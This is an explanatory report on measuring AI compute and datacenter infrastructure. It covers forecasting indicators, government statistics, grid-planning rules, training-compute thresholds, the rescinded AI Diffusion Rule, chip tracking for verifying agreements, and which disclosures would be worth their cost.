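| Likely lead | Indicator | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | Rental prices, waiting times, utilization | Whether new capacity will soon be in use | Rents rise only because servers cost more, or customers leave reserved chips idle |
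| 3–6 months | Chip sales in H100e | Running compute | Cooling or power problems keep delivered chips out of service |
| 6 months | Businesses' own plans to use AI | The share of businesses using AI | An assumption of no change predicts better |
| 6–24 months | Capex guidance and purchase commitments | New datacenter capacity | Spending rises because of prices or accounting, and capacity doesn't |
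| 2–5 years | Grid connections backed by large deposits; planned memory and packaging plants | The upper limit on compute | Developers give up their deposits, or manufacturers delay their plants |

Forecasters can often learn more from a combination of indicators than from any single one. If chip sales and rents both rise, users are probably taking up new capacity as fast as it opens. If sales rise while rents fall, supply is overtaking demand, and further sales no longer indicate more use. If rents fall while token counts grow quickly, more efficient models could be doing the same work with fewer chips. In that case, AI may be spreading even as the hardware market weakens.

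Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 wants to predict how many tokens the world's chips will produce in June 2027. Rents are high, so capacity is probably the constraint. Sevilla's growth rate of 3.4-fold a year implies about 1.8 times as much capacity after six months for a fixed model and input length, and the forecaster uses this as the central forecast. To predict how many businesses will use AI, the forecaster would start from businesses' own plans instead, because existing customers could use all the extra tokens.

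The forecaster should also write down in advance what would change the forecast. If H100 rents fell by a third before March and providers had chips available immediately, capacity would no longer be the constraint, and recent growth in token counts would be a better basis for the June forecast than chip sales.

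## How can governments use infrastructure measures?

Governments have four main uses for infrastructure data, and a measure that works for one can fail for another. For example, a grid operator needs to know how much power a datacenter might draw on the hottest afternoon of the year, but that figure is of little use to a finance ministry, which wants to know who earns the profits and where they pay tax.

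| Purpose | Main question | Most useful measure | What that measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic planning | How large is the AI industry? | Spending on compute | Whether customers gain anything |
| Grid planning | How much power will datacenters need, where and when? | Peak demand at sites with financial backing | What the computing is for |
| Oversight of AI developers | Who can build the most powerful models? | Training compute | How many people use the models |
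| Export control and verification | Where are the chips, and who controls them? | Chip records | What the chips are doing |

### Official AI accounts

Official statistics divide the economy into industries, and AI is spread across dozens of them, including cloud computing, software publishing and professional services. Korinek and McKelvey therefore suggest a satellite account, a set of tables that regroups figures around one subject without changing GDP. Many countries already have one for tourism. An AI account could start with estimates of spending on AI compute and of physical compute. Korinek and McKelvey want agencies to begin while the AI industry is still small, because new statistics take years to develop.

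They would also count training as investment, as national accounts have done with research and development since the international rules changed in 2008. If a developer spends $1 billion training a model that it uses for two years, the account would record $1 billion of investment and then write off the model's value over those two years.

A more radical proposal is "AI GDP", which treats AI systems as a separate economy that buys electricity and computing from the human economy and sells its output back. This would be hard to defend as an official statistic today because its growth rate depends mostly on quality adjustments, the least certain part of the work. An agency could, by contrast, audit spending and chip counts.

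Statistical agencies have begun to measure AI. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for national accounts, recommends showing AI separately within investment in software, although most countries will need several years to apply it. The US Census Bureau already surveys AI adoption. Neither the revised accounts nor the survey will measure how developers divide their compute between training and serving customers.

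Tax revenue is another reason to want such accounts. An unmarried employee earning $100,000 generates roughly $28,000 in US federal income and payroll taxes. If a company replaces that employee with $10,000 of computing, it saves about $98,000, including its own payroll tax, and owes about $20,000 more in corporate tax. Unless the employee finds another job, the government loses around $8,000 a year, or more if the company books the profit abroad.

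Compute data could signal this shift only indirectly, since the same chips can replace an employee or help one work faster. Compute is also still a small tax base. Korinek and McKelvey estimate US compute spending in 2025 at $219 billion. A 10% tax on that would raise about $22 billion, less than half a percent of federal revenue.

International comparisons have begun with cloud computing. OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country* describes a 2025 pilot in which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recorded where nine cloud providers offer AI chips. The providers offered chips suitable for training large models in only 13 of the OECD's 38 member countries. The United States and China had nearly half of the world's public cloud regions.

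The OECD counted regions (clusters of datacenters that a provider sells as one location) and recorded the types of chip available there, but not the number of chips, so a region with 500 H100s looks much like one with 50,000. The count covers nine providers and leaves out Oracle, CoreWeave and companies such as Meta that build datacenters for their own use. It can help a government see whether local firms could rent AI chips without sending data abroad, but it gives little indication of how many people use AI.

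### Better forecasts for the grid

Power planners need better data most urgently, because plants and transmission lines take years to build and customers pay for mistakes. As chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), Rosner wrote to grid operators that improving a forecast by a few percentage points can affect billions of dollars in investment and bills. Current forecasts are much less precise than that. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection that datacenters will use between 6.7% and 12% of US electricity by 2028. The gap between those figures is more electricity than all US datacenters used in 2023.

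Governments have responded with several rules and proposals, which differ in what they collect and from whom.

| Measure | What it covers | Threshold | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Load Forecasting Enhancement Act | Methods for forecasting electricity demand | None | Passed the House on September 15 |
| US datacenter survey (Form EIA-872) | Energy use and characteristics of each datacenter | 1 megawatt of computing equipment | Proposed; comments close on January 26, 2027 |
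| US large-load registry | Large electricity users, as reported by utilities | 50 megawatts | Approved by FERC |
| EU datacenter reporting | Energy, water, waste heat and computing equipment | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | In force; reports due each May |

As introduced in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Load Forecasting Enhancement Act* (2026) would have FERC set up regional boards of federal and state regulators to identify the best forecasting methods. The boards would study, among other things, whether companies requesting large amounts of power had made financial commitments. The bill would not require datacenters to provide new data. FERC would report to Congress within a year. State regulators would have to consider its recommendations within two years of the law's enactment, but they could reject them.

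That is slow compared with the AI industry. If the stock of AI compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will be about 11 times as large after two years.

The clearest support for the bill comes from Ohio, where stricter requirements cut AEP Ohio's datacenter requests from 30 to 13 gigawatts. EPSA's *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand, Protecting Ratepayers* (2026) reports that customers signed binding agreements for only 5.6 gigawatts, less than a fifth of the original total. EPSA represents independent power producers and used the example to argue against letting utilities build plants at customers' expense.

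Power companies' incentives differ, which is a good reason for a neutral forecast. A regulated utility earns a return on what it builds, so it gains if regulators accept a high forecast. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) lists this profit model among the obstacles to removing speculative projects. The chief executive of Vistra, a large power producer, says in *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) that developers' speculation inflated queues across the US, especially in Texas.

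The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) is trying to replace estimates of datacenter energy use with measurements. In March, EIA (2026) announced voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, after identifying 196 companies with datacenters there. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren two weeks later, EIA (2026) said the pilots would ask about annual electricity consumption, on-site generation, cooling and servers. It planned a second round in at least three more states, followed by a mandatory national survey.

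On November 27 the EIA proposed that national survey. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 responses a year and would publish only totals. The notice doesn't list the questions or say whether companies must answer. The EIA plans to run the survey in 2027 and ask about the previous year, so the results will help check existing estimates but will come too late to be a leading indicator.

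The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, will soon require utilities to report their electricity sales to datacenters separately (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The US Energy Information Administration will have to add computing sites to Form 861, on which utilities report their sales, according to a Taiwanese news report (商傳媒, 2026, *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*).

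Governments could check the utility data and the datacenter survey against each other. Suppose utilities report selling 300 terawatt-hours to datacenters, while datacenters report using 340. The 40 terawatt-hour difference could be electricity that datacenters generated themselves, or sales that utilities put in the wrong category.

Annual totals still leave out peak demand, which matters most to a grid operator. A datacenter that uses 613 gigawatt-hours a year might draw a steady 70 megawatts, or it might alternate between 40 and 100. In the second case, the grid has to be able to supply 100 megawatts. Senator Warren's office published a letter asking the EIA to collect hourly and peak use as well as annual consumption. The annual total would be enough to study the spread of AI if it separated AI from ordinary computing.

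The EU's rules don't make that separation. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, datacenters above the threshold report to a European database, and the Commission publishes totals without identifying individual sites. The rules are meant to track efficiency, so operators report water use and reused heat in detail but not how much of their computing is AI. The 50-megawatt US registry covers only very large sites. At the efficiency of OpenAI's datacenters in 2025, 50 megawatts could support about 46,000 H100e, enough to train a powerful model or serve a great many users.

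### Regulating developers by training compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out why regulators might focus on compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but an AI chip is a physical object that only one datacenter can use at a time. Regulators can count chips, and large numbers of them are easy to detect. A few companies also control the most important steps in making them. Governments could therefore use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, direct resources toward some uses, and enforce rules.

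Training-compute thresholds apply this idea to individual models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but unless that argument succeeds, it must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

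An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed would need about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. At the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 an hour, that would cost $16.5 million, which is far too much for most firms that use AI but affordable for many developers. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold by June 2025.

The EU threshold measures the compute used to train a model, which has almost no connection with how widely the model is used. If each token that Google's models process for business customers took 64 billion operations, as in Kimi K2.6, the 46 trillion tokens they process each day would take about 3 × 10^24 operations. Serving those customers would then use as much compute as the EU threshold in under four days, but none of it would count toward the threshold. Because only training counts, a large model crosses the threshold before it has any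 users, and a small one could stay below it even with 100 million users.

The EU law also includes a measure of reach. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on several grounds besides training compute, including its effect on the EU market. The law presumes a large effect once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. This number is a more direct measure of diffusion than training compute, though businesses with access may not use the model much.

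Higher thresholds could miss models that advance the frontier. According to Kaplan's December statement, some of the models that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10^26 operations in 2026 did so. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10^26 as its reporting threshold, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same number. Under California's law, a developer with at least one model above the threshold still has duties, but it needn't publish the required report for each new model below it.

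Kaplan's statement shows how any fixed threshold becomes less effective as algorithms become more efficient. It doesn't show that the EU threshold has already failed, because 9 × 10^25 operations is nine times that threshold. But if algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with 2 × 10^25 in a year and about 3 × 10^24 in two years, which is below the EU threshold.

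Regulators could lower the threshold as algorithms improve. To keep up with sixfold progress, the EU would have to cut its threshold to about 3 × 10^23 after two years. Training at that scale would cost under $500,000 at the same rental price, so the rule would begin to cover university laboratories and small startups. If regulators care only about the leading models, they could set the threshold relative to the largest recent training runs, but the rule would then stop covering a dangerous level of ability once it became cheap to reach.

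Training compute therefore works better as a first filter. Regulators can use it to decide which models to examine, then rely on tests of what the models can do. Developers also have to supply the compute figure themselves. According to Kaplan, outsiders had typically overestimated Anthropic's training compute.

### The short life of the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It divided countries into three groups. The United States' 18 closest partners could import advanced AI chips fairly freely, while countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, would remain almost entirely cut off. Most other countries would face limits.

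The Commerce Department measured chips by total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800. The standard limit for a middle-group country was a total score of 790 million through 2027, equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s. Buyers could import small quantities that did not count toward the limit, and governments could negotiate a higher limit.

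Approved American cloud companies could put up to 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country without using that country's allocation. For a company with 5.0 million H100e, as Google had at the end of 2025, 7% would be 350,000 H100e, seven times the standard national limit. The rule therefore favored American companies' datacenters over locally owned ones.

Most of the requirements were due to take effect on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and that it had told its staff not to enforce it. The department said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

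The limits never took effect, so nobody can say from experience whether they would have worked. The "diffusion" in the rule's title meant the spread of chips and of the most powerful models' parameters, so people in a middle-group country could still have used chatbots hosted in Virginia or Ireland. A limit on chips would mainly have affected who could train models locally, keep sensitive data at home and earn money from datacenters.

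### Chip records and power readings

A future international agreement might limit large training runs, and each country would want evidence that the others were complying. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect governments to get more reliable evidence by tracking chips than by looking for datacenters. Few companies make advanced chips, so a government can start tracking them soon after they are made. Chips are also more directly tied than buildings to the training that an agreement would restrict.

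Power readings are harder to interpret because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Scher and Thiergart also consider it difficult to tell what chips are doing from power use alone.

Inspectors can use chip records to calculate an upper limit on the computing that took place. A datacenter with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If its operator keeps a log and inspectors can confirm the purpose of 20.6 million of those hours, 1 million remain unexplained. Even at full 8-bit speed, the chips could have performed only about 7 × 10^24 operations in that time, too few for a run of 10^25. Scher and Thiergart call this approach compute accounting.

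Inspectors would still have to confirm what the logged hours were used for. They could rerun a sample of the work, but only in a datacenter that both sides trust with commercial and military secrets. With political agreement, inspectors could visit sites and count chips today, but most of the technical methods need years of research. Scher and Thiergart also warn that better algorithms would weaken a limit on training compute, just as they weaken domestic thresholds.

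Sales records alone would not be enough for either export controls or an agreement. They show the first buyer, but chips can later move or change owners. A cloud company can also rent its chips to a developer in another country without moving them. For example, a register of chip locations would not have changed when Anthropic rented Colossus 1.

### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control. Export controls on AI chips are an example. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower connections. A year later, the US dropped the connection limit and tightened the limits on computing performance. Nvidia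 responded with the H20, which has a much lower peak speed but faster memory.

Each product was a legal response to a published rule and made the official measure less informative. When designers were trying to improve every aspect of a chip together, peak speed was a reasonable guide to what the chip could do. Once the rule penalized speed alone, Nvidia had a reason to sell chips that were better in other ways.

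Thresholds for datacenters create similar pressure. If sites above 75 megawatts face an audit and smaller ones don't, as in Texas, some developers will plan sites of 74 megawatts. The number of large projects would then fall even if demand for AI hadn't changed. Rewards can inflate a measure in the same way. If the OECD ranked countries by how many cloud regions offer AI chips, a government could climb the ranking by subsidizing a few hundred chips in a new region, even if hardly anyone used them.

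Some rules can make a measure more useful. Under the December law, utilities must obtain financial guarantees or other funding before they build for a covered datacenter, as EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) reports. Operators may still owe their share of grid costs if they end the contract. Power requests with this financial backing should predict construction better than earlier requests did. FERC has 90 days to propose the detailed cost-sharing rules.

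Agencies can limit distortion by using one measure for enforcement and keeping others only for statistics. A company has less reason to adjust what it tells a statistical office if the answer can't affect its taxes, subsidies or permits. The EIA's planned survey has this advantage because its answers would be covered by a federal law that protects confidential statistics.

### Which disclosures would be worth the cost?

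The paperwork would be cheap. Voltgrid News reports that the EIA estimates the yearly cost of its survey at $1,158,268, or about $830 per response.

A more serious objection is that reporting could reveal sensitive information. Developers keep most of their compute figures from rivals, and an attacker could use detailed records of a site's power and cooling. Publishing only totals usually solves this, but not where there are few operators. If a state has two datacenter companies and the published total is 500 megawatts, the company that uses 300 can work out that its competitor uses 200. An agency would have to combine the figures for such states or delay publishing them.

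Companies can also challenge surveys in court. In 2024 the EIA used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, but it stopped after two mining companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive, as Kearney reported for Reuters. Running pilots and seeking public comment first should make a survey easier to defend, but the first national figures will then come several years into the AI boom.

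Given these costs, governments should ask for a few figures that nobody outside the companies can estimate well. In order of how much they would add to knowledge of AI's spread, the best candidates are:

1. Chip-hours that AI developers and cloud companies use to serve outside customers, reported confidentially each quarter, with internal agents and recommendation systems counted separately.
2. Electricity that datacenters actually use, including power they generate themselves, with AI separated from other computing.
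3. What happened to each large request for grid power.
4. Where advanced chips are and which company controls them.

The first would narrow the largest gap in the evidence, since the share of AI compute that serves outside users could be anywhere from about a fifth to four-fifths. The EIA's datacenter survey could supply much of the second if it included a question about AI chips.

The third would be most useful to grid planners. In a filing described in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026), the US Energy Department favored continuously tracking whether projects enter service or are delayed, reduced or cancelled. After a few years, planners could calculate how often each kind of request had led to a working datacenter, instead of applying one utility's experience to another. Developers would disclose little new information, because utilities already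 know about the requests.

Chip locations are the lowest priority for measuring AI use because they add so little to what is known about it, but they would be the top priority for export control. A government might reasonably accept higher costs to collect them for that purpose. Its security agencies could keep those records while its statistics office counts how much computing reaches users.
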